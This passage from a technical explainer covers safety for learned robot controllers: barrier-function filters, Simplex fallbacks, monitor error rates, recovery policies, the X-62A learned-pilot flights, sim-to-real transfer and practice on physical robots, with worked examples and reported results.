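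Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *FAITH* a large benefit from training with the filter in place and keeping it afterwards. In a simulated task where a car earns reward for driving in circles, the policy achieved an average return of 19.2, compared with 9.0 when it was trained without being able to adapt to the filter's corrections. The difference is probably large because this task rewards driving close to the boundary, so the filter intervenes often. A policy trained without a filter has little to adapt to if the filter rarely intervenes.

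### Experiments on real machines

Muraccioli and colleagues took a publicly available policy for a seven-joint Kinova arm, trained without safety constraints, and added a CBF filter for joint position, speed, torque and self-collision. In normal use, with the arm moving between two targets 20 cm apart, the filter caused no measurable loss of performance, and statistical tests put any additional deviation below half a millimetre. The team then started the arm from a posture the policy had not been trained for. The filter kept the arm within its limits, whereas without it a joint exceeded its limit and the protective system shut the arm down.

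Their second machine was a Unitree H1 humanoid with 19 joints. Its walking policy had already been trained for safety with a method that randomly ends episodes when the policy violates a constraint. The team ran the policy for about a minute with each of two filters. One minimized changes to the policy's motor torques, and the other minimized changes to the resulting accelerations.

| Violations per second on the real H1 | Policy alone | Torque-based filter | Acceleration-based filter |
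|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Motor torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

The torque-based filter cut the total by 92 percent, which is good evidence that a runtime filter can add protection to a policy trained under constraints. But nearly all the improvement came from torque limits, which the filter can enforce directly. Speed violations fell by only a quarter with one filter and rose with the other, although one-minute runs are too short to distinguish small differences from chance. In simulation, both filters eliminated every violation.

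For safety reasons, the team measured the effect on walking only in simulation, with 200 trials per controller. Under fast walking commands, the policy alone lasted a median of 2.59 seconds. Every trial ended because a joint exceeded its limits or parts of the robot collided with each other. With the filters, the medians were 2.96 and 3.10 seconds, and every trial ended in a fall. When the team let the unfiltered policy continue after violations, it lasted about as long as the filtered versions. The filters therefore protected the joints without making the robot any better or worse at walking. A falling humanoid is still dangerous to a person standing nearby, even if all its joints stay within their limits.

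*Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* tested obstacle avoidance in three drone flights through a cluttered, netted space. The drone reached its goal each time without a collision, and the barrier values never became negative. Conditions were favourable because cameras around the room measured the drone's state 240 times a second. The main controller was conventional, so the flights tested the filter but not its combination with a learned policy.

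In *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a drone received a constant command to fly at 1 metre per second down a hallway full of obstacles. The filter steered it around and over them, making it deviate from the commanded speed with each correction, until it reached a dead end and hovered. The drone kept to all the original distance constraints, though the combined barrier value dipped slightly below zero at times, probably because of model errors and changing observations. Such filters can prevent a crash at a dead end, but finding another route requires a planner.

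A runtime filter depends on accurate perception. In *PAC-MAN*, Yang, Li and Ames (2026) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to keep every part of its body away from a thrown ball. In simulation, where the robot used a fixed head camera and was reset after each throw, a filter raised one policy's success rate from 83 to 97 percent, but it received the ball's exact position from the simulator. The physical robot lacked this information and ran without the filter, using a different policy that had learned from a simpler barrier-based reward. It avoided 19 of 20 balls, though with so few throws the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 75 to nearly 100 percent.

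### When the guarantee fails

A filter guarantees safety only if its model of the machine, its estimate of the current state and its definition of the safe set are all correct.

In the H1 experiment, the mass in the manufacturer's model differed from the robot's real mass by more than 8 kg, over a tenth of its body weight. The team corrected part of the error and added an observer, a program that estimates unexplained forces from the robot's motion. The observer reacts late, especially when a foot hits the ground, and this delay probably contributed to the remaining speed violations.

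Muraccioli and colleagues also derive how far an error can push a machine past its limit. In the wall example, suppose the robot may move up to $\delta$ faster than commanded. The condition on $h$ then weakens to $dh/dt \ge -\alpha h - \delta$, which guarantees only that

$$h \ge -\frac{\delta}{\alpha}$$

With $\delta = 0.1$ metres per second and $\alpha = 1$, the robot may end up 10 cm too close. Raising $\alpha$ to 2 halves this distance but requires twice the deceleration at a given speed, which the brakes cannot deliver at full speed. Enlarging the required gap by 10 cm is simpler, but it works only if $\delta$ is the largest possible error.

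A larger margin around detected obstacles does not help when the state estimate omits an obstacle entirely, as when a camera misses a worker.

The safe set can also omit important hazards. Zhang and colleagues used FAITH to train a simulated G1 humanoid to stay out of an area representing a person, even after a push. They did not count a fall as unsafe because their aim was to protect the person. The robot learned to fall away from the area when it could not keep its balance. This is sensible with one bystander, but a second person might be standing where the robot lands. They measured harm by how far the robot's body entered the area and did not include the force of an impact.

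Some guarantees also rest on a narrow definition of safety. According to Krasowski and colleagues, developers often settle for *passive safety*, which does not count unavoidable collisions caused by others. The warehouse robot would then count as safe if it is standing still when a worker walks into it. This is reasonable for a light robot in an open area, but less so for one that has stopped in front of an emergency exit.

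Finally, there may be no safe command left. For example, a humanoid that stumbles may have to exceed a joint's torque limit to avoid hitting something. On uneven ground in simulation, two versions of Muraccioli and colleagues' filter had infeasibility rates of about 5 and 11 percent. When no feasible command existed, the filter either damped the joints or temporarily returned control to the policy with its torques capped. Either way, the formal guarantee no longer applied. FAITH instead looks for the action with the least predicted harm. For pushes after which every tested controller entered the protected area, it reduced the average depth of entry by about 40 percent compared with no filter, while simpler barrier filters reduced it by 31 to 35 percent.

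### The cost of caution

Each allowance for error reduces the robot's space or speed. If we ignore the robot's own width, a gap of 0.5 metres on each side of a 1.5-metre aisle leaves a lane 0.5 metres wide. Adding 0.2 metres on each side for sensor error narrows the lane to 0.1 metres. The full gap of 0.85 metres from the barrier calculation leaves no lane at all.

The problem is worse when people are moving nearby. If a filter assumes that a worker may walk at 1.6 metres per second in any direction, and the robot needs 1.1 seconds to complete its step and stop, the worker could by then be anywhere within 1.76 metres of their current position. The robot has to treat a circle about 3.5 metres across as occupied. In a busy aisle it would spend much of its time standing still, and Thumm and colleagues note that sudden stops are uncomfortable for people and hard on the machine.

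Zhang and colleagues measured the trade-off with the simulated G1 walking near protected areas. One set of filters modelled the humanoid's body as a disc that could change velocity instantly. The team varied $\alpha$ and ran 4,096 trials per controller.

| Controller | Trials without a violation | Share of unfiltered return |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 100% |
| Simple barrier, $\alpha = 0$ | 99.95% | 86% |
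| Simple barrier, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 99.95% | 90% |
| Simple barrier, $\alpha = 1$ | 99.71% | 97% |
| Simple barrier, $\alpha = 5$ | 94.80% | 98% |
| FAITH, a learned filter | 99.95% | 97% |

At $\alpha = 0$, the simple filter never lets the robot's body move closer to a protected area, which lowers the return by 14 percent. At $\alpha = 5$, the filter hardly slows the robot, but it allows approaches that the real robot cannot stop in time, and about 213 trials contained a violation. FAITH is only slightly better than the simple filter at $\alpha = 1$, with about two violations instead of twelve and almost the same return. A well-tuned simple filter therefore provided most of the benefit in this task. Its model of the robot's dynamics was wrong, however, so only tests could show which settings were safe.

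In tasks that require contact, such as polishing a surface or inserting a plug, a filter has to limit force instead of distance. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a limit of 5 newtons on a cable. Approaches that combine language models, compliant control and such filters still have difficulty when contact begins or changes, or when shapes and materials vary.

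### Making filters less cautious

Engineers can shrink the margins by learning the size of the model's errors from data. If they assume a worst-case braking error for every floor but recordings show it only on wet concrete, the filter can use a smaller allowance elsewhere. But a finite set of recordings may not contain the largest error. Krasowski and colleagues point out that Wabersich and Zeilinger's predictive filter, which uses a statistical model of the machine, cannot give a hard guarantee for this reason. It could do so only by assuming a fixed bound on the disturbances. Another approach keeps several candidate models and discards those that contradict the machine's observed behaviour. Like SBSRL, it depends on having a good model among the candidates.

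Margins can also change during operation. Suppose the sensor error is 0.2 metres at long range but only 0.05 at 1 metre. The cap at a reading of 1 metre then rises from 0.15 to 0.30 metres per second, which doubles the permitted speed without weakening the guarantee. Changing the margin is easy to justify when the sensor's accuracy depends on distance in a known way, but riskier when the margin depends on recent experience. For example, after an hour on a dry floor, the estimated braking error is small, so the robot approaches a patch of spilled oil with its narrowest margin.

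A third option is to learn the filter itself, as FAITH does without a model of the machine. One network learns to predict the worst harm that will follow an action, and a second learns to change the policy's command just enough to keep that prediction below the limit. In a simple test problem with a known solution, FAITH avoided all violations whenever the starting state made this possible, and its return was within 1 percent of the best safe controller's. It was also 18 times faster than a search through about a thousand sampled actions, which matters for a humanoid with 29 joints.

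But the learned filter depends heavily on how it is trained. When Zhang and colleagues halved the maximum weight on safety in the same test problem, the share of safe runs fell only from 100 to 99.99 percent, but at a quarter of the weight it fell to 0.01 percent. Training without recordings in which the robot followed its safest known actions lowered the share to 84 percent on average, with large differences between training runs. Zhang and colleagues state that the filter has no formal guarantee. Their physical G1 recovered from a light push, and after a strong one it fell in the direction away from a stack of boxes, but they published no violation rates for the hardware.

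## Switching to a trusted fallback

A safety filter changes individual commands but otherwise leaves the learned policy in control. Engineers can also have a simpler controller take over completely when the policy becomes unreliable. The general approach is called runtime assurance, and its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s.

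### The Simplex architecture

Simplex combines two controllers with a rule for choosing between them. The advanced controller, here the learned policy, performs well but is unverified. The fallback controller is slower or clumsier, but engineers have good evidence that it keeps the machine safe. At each step, the decision rule predicts where the machine will be at the next check and whether the fallback could still keep it safe from there. The policy continues if the fallback could; otherwise, the fallback takes over immediately.

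The safety argument then depends on the fallback and the decision rule, which can be ordinary code. A team can retrain the policy without redoing the argument, because the argument doesn't depend on any assumptions about the policy.

Suppose the warehouse robot is 4 metres from a wall and driving towards it at 1.5 metres per second. It must stay at least 0.5 metres away. The fallback needs 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 1.5 m/s². The policy normally turns into a side aisle after about 1.3 seconds, when the robot is 2 metres from the wall.

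| Fallback takes over after | Distance from the wall | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 3.25 m | Stops at 2.20 m, before the policy would have turned |
| 1.6 s | 1.60 m | Stops at 0.55 m |
| 1.7 s | 1.45 m | Stops at 0.40 m, which is too close |
| 2.0 s | 1.00 m | Hits the wall at about 0.4 m/s |

The fallback can recover only if it takes over at 1.55 metres or more. A rule that runs ten times a second must switch after 1.6 seconds at the latest, because the next check would be too late. Switching after 0.5 seconds is also safe, but it would interrupt every trip through the side aisle, so the team would gain little from training a policy.

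The rule must also determine when the policy may resume. If the policy regains control as soon as the robot is barely recoverable, the two controllers can alternate several times a second. Designers therefore usually require a larger safety margin to return control to the policy than to take it away.

### What triggers a switch

The most direct trigger is a prediction that the machine is about to leave the region from which the fallback can recover. For the wall, a short formula gives that region. For an aircraft, a computer can simulate the backup manoeuvre and check that it ends safely, much as a predictive safety filter does. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes such a check, tested on a simulation of a modified F-16 whose main controller was a neural network trained with RL.

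Disagreement among several networks trained to make the same prediction can also trigger the fallback. SOOPER uses this disagreement to decide whether its cautious prior policy should act. If five networks predict stopping distances between 0.74 and 0.77 metres, the floor probably resembles the training data. If their predictions range from 0.7 to 1.4 metres, the fallback should take over. But networks trained on the same data can also make similar predictions that are all wrong.

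A monitor can instead compare the current input with the training data and switch to the fallback when the input looks unfamiliar, as with the ladder that never appeared in training. This may cause a needless switch when the unfamiliar input is harmless, such as a new poster on the wall. The monitor may also miss a danger that looks familiar, such as a worker in ordinary clothes stepping out from behind a shelf.

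All these triggers need a threshold, and conformal prediction is a way to set one from test data. Suppose the team makes 99 test stops and records how much further the robot rolled each time than the monitor predicted. It sorts the errors from smallest to largest and takes the 95th, say 12 cm. If the next stop happens under the same conditions, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It will therefore be at most 12 cm with a probability of at least 95 percent, however poor the prediction model is. In general, for $n$ tests and an accepted failure rate $\alpha$, the bound is the error in position

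$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

The decision rule adds the 12 cm to its margin and switches at 1.67 metres instead of 1.55.

A robot that makes 200 stops a day could still exceed this bound on about ten of them. A 99.9 percent bound requires at least 999 test stops. The probability is an average over all conditions. If 4 percent of stops are on wet concrete, the bound could fail on every one of them and still hold for 96 percent of all stops. If the warehouse changes its floor coating, the guarantee no longer applies.

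### False and missed alarms

The separate judge that Chen and colleagues tested missed 23 percent of dangerous tasks and wrongly flagged 10 percent of safe ones. If one task in 1,000 were dangerous, 10,000 tasks would produce about eight correct alarms and 999 false ones. The robot would stop needlessly about 130 times for every danger it avoided. Its operators would be tempted to raise the alarm threshold, and the judge would then miss more dangers.

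Error rates for monitors on physical robots are harder to find. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits* describes PRISM, a monitor developed with Siemens that warns an operator when a humanoid may be unable to stop safely. The team used simulation to find rare states in which stopping would fail, and Siemens demonstrated the monitor on a commercial robot just over four feet tall. The announcement calls the tests successful but gives no false-alarm or missed-alarm rates.

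In *SafeExplorer*, a simulated two-legged walker switched to a recovery controller when its height and tilt were too far from upright standing. In one set of runs, 61 percent of the falls happened in episodes where this trigger never fired. A robot that sank straight down never got far enough from upright, by this measure, to set it off. One of the recovery controllers in these runs could prevent at least 96 percent of falls in a separate test, but it could not act unless the trigger fired.

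### Learned recovery policies

If no conventional fallback exists, a team can train one. *SafeExplorer* uses a recovery network trained beforehand to stand and stabilise the robot. During training on the main task, the main policy acts while the robot's posture stays within a region close to upright, and the recovery network acts outside it. The region starts small and grows as the main policy improves.

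This arrangement complicates learning, because an ordinary algorithm would treat the recovery network's actions as the main policy's own. SafeExplorer computes the main policy's reward-based updates only from steps on which that policy acted. It also trains the policy to imitate recovery actions, but only from successful recoveries. This condition mattered on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot whose recovery network succeeded in only 70 to 91 percent of its attempts. The full method reached the target reward in all ten training runs, while versions without this condition reached it in at most two.

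Compared with PPO, SafeExplorer reduced training falls by a factor of 255 on the two-legged HalfCheetah, 43 on Ant and 21 on a model of the Unitree Go1 quadruped. But training the recovery networks also caused falls. If those falls are included in the total for a single training run, the factors shrink to 21, 2 and 2.8. Reusing a recovery network for several tasks would mean fewer of these falls per task.

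A policy trained with help may also depend on it:

| Simulated robot | Reward with recovery help | Reward alone | Steps under recovery late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,671 | 4,670 | 0% |
| Ant | 2,906 | 2,912 | 0% |
| Go1 | 5,384 | 4,800 | 5% |
| Walker2D | 636 | 260 | 27% |

HalfCheetah and Ant learned to work without the recovery network. Without it, Go1 lost 11 percent of its reward and fell about 0.4 times per episode. Walker2D, the two-legged walker with the faulty trigger, lost more than half of its reward even with the trigger corrected. A team that removes the fallback after training therefore needs to test the policy again without it.

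The Walker2D experiments also showed that the robot fell more often when the recovery network took control later. With no recovery network, it fell about 38,000 times in training. When the network took control a quarter of the way from upright to a fall, the robot fell 9,600 times, but its reward was 25 percent lower than without recovery. It fell 17,700 times when the network took control 45 percent of the way to a fall, and 30,000 times at 85 percent.

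These results used a recovery network that saved 97 percent of robots about to fall. An unreliable fallback can be worse than none. With the earliest trigger, networks that saved only 72 or 58 percent led to roughly three times as many falls as using no recovery network, and the main policy failed to learn the task. *SafeExplorer* recommends screening a recovery controller before any task training by starting it from 200 states in which the robot would almost certainly fall and counting how often it prevents the fall.

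### Wrapping a finished policy

Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, propose a switch that works with many existing policies and requires no model of the machine. Their CALF-Wrapper uses the policy's critic, a network from training that estimates the future return. It stores the highest estimate accepted so far, $v^\dagger$, and normally lets the policy act only if the estimate for the current state $s_t$ is higher by at least a threshold $\nu$:

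$$\hat{v}(s_t) \ge v^\dagger + \nu$$

Otherwise the fallback acts, except that the policy sometimes acts instead, at random, with a probability that shrinks over time. Once the machine has reached its goal, the fallback always acts.

If the fallback eventually brings the machine to the goal and keeps it there with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ from every starting state, the combination is guaranteed to do the same. The proof requires an upper limit on the critic's estimates. For example, if the estimate starts at −20, cannot exceed 0 and must rise by 0.5 each time, the policy can qualify at most 40 times. The random turns also run out, so the fallback eventually has permanent control. The guarantee therefore holds even if the critic's estimates are wrong.

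But Malaniya and colleagues state that the wrapper neither detects nor prevents violations of safety constraints. A wrapped warehouse robot could hit a worker, reach the drop-off point later, and still satisfy the theorem. The basic result also sets no deadline for reaching the goal, although they derive probability bounds on the time under stronger assumptions about how quickly the fallback approaches it. The guarantee also requires a fallback that works from every state, which is hard to achieve for a machine that can fall over or break.

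They tested the wrapper on four simulated tasks, with 100 trials per setting. In one task, a motor had to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there. A well-trained policy alone succeeded in 77 percent of trials, and the fallback alone succeeded in all of them. A cautious setting of the wrapper also succeeded every time and earned a higher return than either controller alone, with the fallback supplying 85 percent of the actions. With a poorly trained policy and the loosest setting, the success rate fell to 2 percent. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because each trial ended after 200 steps, long before the fallback was due to take over permanently.

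### Learned pilots on the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is an F-16 fighter modified to imitate other aircraft and test new control software. It has flown under learned controllers with safety pilots aboard as the fallback. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) dates the first of these flights under the agency's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme to early December 2022.

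Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. DefenseScoop (2024) places them between December 2022 and September 2023. The Air Force Research Laboratory counts 12 flights in the first half of December 2022, but these included controllers from a second programme, so it is unclear how many are among the 21.

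In September 2023, the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose encounters, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots could disengage the AI independently, and Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights.

The aircraft also has automatic limits. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis for a planned formation-flying test, describes such limits on the X-62A and a similar Learjet. The limits keep experiments within a smaller range of flight conditions than the aircraft can handle, which leaves room to recover if a controller reaches the edge of that range. In the planned test, one runtime assurance system prevents collisions, the aircraft's safety trips act as a second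 switch, and a pilot watches both. The dogfights may have used a different arrangement, but the Air Force Research Laboratory says the safety trip system let engineers update a controller and fly it again within hours.

The flights are good evidence that this kind of protection makes it practical to test unverified controllers, but weaker evidence about the controllers themselves. The software changes averaged almost 4,800 lines per flight, so no single version could build up a long record. Even 21 flights without an intervention would be compatible with an intervention rate of up to 13 percent. Kohler's statement also covers only the pilots' switch, not automatic trips, and officials declined to tell Defense News how often the AI had won (*US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet*, 2024).

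A later test on the same aircraft evaluated a safety system that blends commands with those of a backup controller. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that the system passed all 14 test points in September 2024, including deliberate attempts to break the limits. However, a human pilot was flying the aircraft, not a learned policy.

### Where switching fails

Simplex requires a controller that engineers already trust, and some tasks have none. The fallback only has to reach a safe state, not finish the task. For a wheeled robot, that usually means stopping. A humanoid may collapse if its power is cut, and the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute notes that even moving to a neutral standing pose can be dangerous if the robot is holding something or is surrounded by people. A robot holding a hot pan may have no simple action that is safe in every kitchen. In software, default rules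 can often serve as the fallback if they still suit the current conditions.

The scheme also fails when the monitor and the policy make the same mistake. Suppose the policy drives dangerously towards a worker once in 1,000 approaches and the monitor misses 1 percent of these cases. If the errors are independent, the monitor misses a dangerous approach once in 100,000 approaches. But if a fifth of the policy's errors occur because the camera missed the worker, and the monitor uses the same camera, the rate rises to about one in 4,800. A separate sensor could lower this rate, but improving the monitor's software would barely change it.

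A human fallback needs time to notice the alarm, understand the situation and act. If a remote operator takes 2 seconds instead of the automatic fallback's 0.2, the warehouse robot must raise the alarm 4.25 metres from the wall, before the timeline above begins. In the X-62A's closest encounters, the gap between the two aircraft would have closed in 1.1 seconds if 1,200 miles per hour was their closing speed. The safety pilots were trained, on board and watching a single aircraft. An operator responsible for twenty warehouse robots would probably need much longer to work out which one was in trouble and why.

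## From simulation to the physical machine

Filters and fallbacks limit the damage a bad policy can do, but a robot that triggers them every few minutes is of little use. How often it triggers them depends largely on how closely the training conditions matched those on the real machine.

Most policies learn in simulation, where experience is easy to collect in large amounts. In As and colleagues' training, for example, 8,192 simulated robots collect 341 days of experience in one hour of simulated time. But the simulator differs from the real machine, so the policy behaves differently on the real machine than in simulation. This difference in behaviour is called the sim-to-real gap.

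### What simulators get wrong

Contact is hard to simulate accurately. Many simulators treat a robot's foot and the floor as rigid bodies and calculate the forces between them at fixed time steps. With steps of 5 milliseconds, a foot moving at 1 metre per second can sink 5 millimetres into the floor before the simulator detects the contact. The force that then pushes the foot out may differ from that of a real impact. Soft materials such as cloth are even harder to model.

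**Friction.** Suppose the warehouse robot learned on a simulated dry floor, where it brakes at 1.5 m/s² and stops from full speed within 0.75 metres. On a wet floor that halves the braking, it is still moving at about 1.1 m/s after braking for 0.75 metres.

On a physical robot, sensor readings and commands take time to travel. A leg joint turning at 10 radians per second moves 23 degrees in 40 milliseconds, so a policy trained in a simulator without this delay corrects a position the leg has already left. These late corrections can build up into violent shaking.

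**Motor limits.** The torque $\tau$ that an idealised electric motor can deliver falls as its speed $\omega$ rises:

$$\tau_{\max} = \tau_0\left(1 - \frac{\omega}{\omega_0}\right)$$

Here $\tau_0$ is the torque at standstill and $\omega_0$ is the speed at which no torque remains. At half that speed, the motor can produce only half its standstill torque. If the simulator omits this limit, the policy can learn to recover from a stumble with a fast kick that the real leg cannot perform.

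Sensors on a physical robot are noisy. A tilt sensor that is off by 3 degrees makes the robot lean by 3 degrees whenever it tries to stand upright. Glare and blur degrade camera images.

*Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (Ter, Adetifa and Udekwe, 2025) warns that even small modelling errors or delays can make a learned policy unstable on real hardware. RL training adds to the problem because it favours any behaviour that earns reward in the simulator, including behaviour that works only because the simulator is wrong.

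### Measuring the machine

The first remedy is *system identification*, which means measuring the machine and adjusting the simulator to match. Engineers send the real robot a series of commands, record its movements $x_t^{\text{real}}$ and run the same commands in the simulator. They then choose the simulator's parameters $\theta$ (masses, friction, delays and so on) to make the two recordings as similar as possible:

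$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \sum_t \big\|x_t^{\text{real}} - x_t^{\text{sim}}(\theta)\big\|^2$$

For example, if the warehouse robot takes 0.75, 0.79 and 0.83 metres to stop from 1.5 metres per second in three tests, it decelerates at between 1.36 and 1.5 m/s².

Errors can cancel out in such tests. A robot that is 10 percent heavier than assumed, with motors that are 10 percent stronger, accelerates as the simulator predicts but carries 10 percent more energy into a collision. Weighing the parts separately avoids this mistake and would also have exposed the 8 kg error in the manufacturer's model of the H1 humanoid.

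Some effects are too complicated to model with a few parameters, so teams can train a network on recordings from the real machine and add it to the simulator. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2024), a survey of RL on physical robots, describes how researchers modelled the motors of four-legged robots this way. It also identifies learned corrections for a racing drone's perception and movement as a key part of the method that brought the drone to the level of human champions.

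### Varying the simulator

Measurements never match every floor, load and battery charge. *Domain randomisation* therefore changes the simulator's parameters at random during training, usually at the start of each episode, so that the policy has to work across a whole range of machines and surroundings. If $\xi$ stands for one random set of parameters, training searches for

$$\max_\pi \; E_{\xi}\Big[E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t \;\Big|\; \xi\Big]\Big]$$

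In 2018, Jie Tan and colleagues at Google used these ranges, among others, for Minitaur, a small four-legged robot:

| Parameter | Range in training |
|---|---|
| Mass | 80–120% of the measured value |
| Motor strength | 80–120% of the standard value |
| Friction coefficient of the ground | 0.5–1.25 |
| Delay | 0–40 ms |
| Battery voltage | 14.0–16.8 V |

A wider range makes the policy more robust but often slower. If the warehouse robot's braking varies between 0.75 and 1.5 m/s² and the policy cannot detect which applies, the robot must start braking 1.5 metres before each stop, twice the distance it needs on a dry floor.

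The policy can be less cautious if it can infer the conditions from recent experience. If the wheels have turned further than the robot has moved, for instance, the floor is probably slippery. One way to train such a policy is *privileged learning*, which Tang and colleagues report is common for four-legged robots. The team first trains a teacher policy that receives exact information about the terrain from the simulator. A student policy then learns to reproduce the teacher's actions from ordinary sensor readings, often collected over an extended period.

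Randomisation has two weaknesses that matter for safety. First, it covers only a limited range of conditions. Ice or spilled oil can reduce the friction coefficient to about 0.1, far below anything Minitaur encountered in training. Second, training maximises average reward. If low friction, a heavy load and a weak battery each occur independently in a tenth of episodes, all three coincide in one episode out of 1,000, and a policy that fails in every such episode loses very little average reward. In a real warehouse they may coincide much more often, for example on wet winter mornings when deliveries are large.

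### Disturbances and limits

Teams also push the simulated robot's body at random moments and add noise to its sensor readings. A push that changes the speed of a 40 kg robot by half a metre per second has the same effect as a force of 200 newtons for a tenth of a second. The real robot will trip on cables and brush against shelves, and recovering from these is similar to recovering from the simulated pushes. Random pushes are less useful for preparing the robot for lasting changes such as a bent axle.

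Another precaution is to set the same limits on joint speed and torque in the simulator and on the real robot. The limits keep the robot within the range where the simulator is most accurate and reduce the force of any mistaken movement. They should match because a policy trained with stronger motors may depend on torque that the real robot's limits don't allow. Limits that are too strict can cause a fall, since recovering from a stumble takes fast, forceful movements.

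### Releasing a policy in stages

Even a well-prepared policy can contain a simple error, such as a sensor reading with the wrong sign, so a cautious team releases the policy in stages.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation beyond the training range | How quickly performance declines on slippery floors or with heavy loads | Anything the simulator lacks |
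| Robot suspended from a frame | Reversed motors, wrong sensor signs, delays, shaking | Grip, balance and impacts |
| Empty room, slowly at first | Falls, slipping and real stopping distances | Responses to people and clutter |
| Supervised trial on site | Glare, crowded aisles, unfamiliar objects | Rare events, and behaviour without a supervisor |
| Limited service with few robots | Wear, night shifts, people who grow careless around the robot | Failures that occur once in many thousands of hours |

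If a tilt sensor has the wrong sign, a robot suspended from a frame moves its legs in the wrong direction, and an engineer can see the mistake. On the floor, the same robot would push itself over. But hanging is unfamiliar to a policy trained only with the robot's feet on the ground, so strange movements on the frame do not prove that the robot will walk badly.

The supervised trial needs careful records. If a supervisor presses the stop button when the robot is two metres from a worker, nobody learns whether the robot would have stopped by itself. Counting every such intervention as a failure gives a cautious estimate, and replaying the scene in simulation can sometimes show what the robot would have done. Teams should also decide in advance what result allows the next stage, because they may be tempted to explain failures away when a deadline is near. A retrained policy has to go through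 the stages again, although the early ones take little time.

### Where RL works on physical robots

Tang and colleagues rate published work by where researchers tested it. Level 0 means simulation only. Level 1 covers limited laboratory conditions, and Level 2 covers diverse ones. Level 3 covers confined real-world conditions, and Level 4 covers diverse ones. Level 5 means the method is part of a commercial product.

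Four-legged walking is the most mature skill that robots learn with RL. ANYbotics, Swiss-Mile and Boston Dynamics have reported using RL in robots for tasks such as industrial inspection and delivery. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2025), a short version of their survey, Tang and colleagues explain that movement on the ground is relatively stable and easy to simulate. RL is less mature for two-legged robots and drones, partly because a control error more easily leads to a crash.

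In navigation, RL has worked best as one component of a larger system. Most commercial robots still navigate with conventional methods, because learned ones lack safety guarantees and are harder to interpret. Tang and colleagues describe a large field test in which a learned cruise-control policy ran on 100 vehicles to smooth traffic. The policy's designers put fixed limits on its commands, much like a simple safety filter.

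Robot arms do well when engineers can list the objects and tasks in advance, as in grasping or assembly. Picking up and placing arbitrary objects is much harder. Mobile manipulation, where a robot moves around and handles objects, has succeeded mainly at short tasks. The robot's large workspace makes trial and error in the real world dangerous, so most training takes place in simulation.

Successes are rarest where robots work with people or with other robots. People are difficult to simulate accurately, and a policy cannot safely learn by trial and error with them. For groups of robots, the short version of the survey also reports a lack of stable algorithms that work at scale.

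The levels measure how widely researchers have tested a method, regardless of how difficult or dangerous the task is. Level 5 therefore means that a company sells a robot that uses the method, but not that the robot is safe among pedestrians. Tang and colleagues call their ratings partly subjective because many publications describe only a single real-world trial.

Humanoids have advanced since the survey, as the walking and ball-dodging experiments showed, but neither experiment involved working alongside people. Some of the strongest recent results for robot arms come from learning on the physical robot.

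### Practice on the real machine

Physical Intelligence, which Levine co-founded, trained a VLA to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes. Cloth, liquids and bending cardboard are difficult to simulate, and the company instead used demonstrations and practice on real robots. _π*0.6_ (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, called RECAP.

The model first learns from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots, then from demonstrations of the specific task. The robot then attempts the task, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure. During some attempts, an expert watches and takes over by remote control to correct mistakes. The team then retrains the model on all the data and can repeat the cycle.

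The reward is −1 for every time step, with a large penalty if the attempt fails. A second network, the value function, learns to predict the return from the current situation. In a successful attempt, this amounts to predicting how many steps remain. RECAP uses its predictions to judge what the robot did over the next 50 steps, about a second at the robot's control rate:

$$A = \sum_{k=t}^{t+49} r_k + V(o_{t+50}) - V(o_t)$$

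Here $V(o_t)$ is the predicted return from what the robot observes at step $t$. If the predicted number of remaining steps falls from 1,000 to 930 over 50 steps, the robot has made 70 steps' worth of progress and $A$ is +20. If it falls only to 980, $A$ is −30. The team marks actions as good when $A$ exceeds a threshold, which it usually sets so that about 40 percent of the new attempts count as good. It always marks the experts' corrections as good. The model trains on both good and bad actions with their labels, and in use it receives the label for a good action.

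| Task | Autonomous attempts | Attempts with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Espresso, one round | 414 | 429 |
| Varied laundry | 450 | 287 |
| Boxes, each of two rounds | 600 | 360 |
| T-shirts and shorts, each of two rounds | 300 | 0 |

These numbers describe how the team collected training data, so they are not a measure of how often a finished robot needs help.

Amin and colleagues report success rates of 90 percent or more on all the tasks except varied laundry. On espresso and varied laundry, practice on the robot more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. But in box assembly, successes per hour fell after the first round of practice and doubled only after the second.

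In a separate test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97 percent of the time. This is good evidence that practice can remove a fault, but the team had to know about the fault and recreate it hundreds of times, which would be impossible with a fault that injures people.

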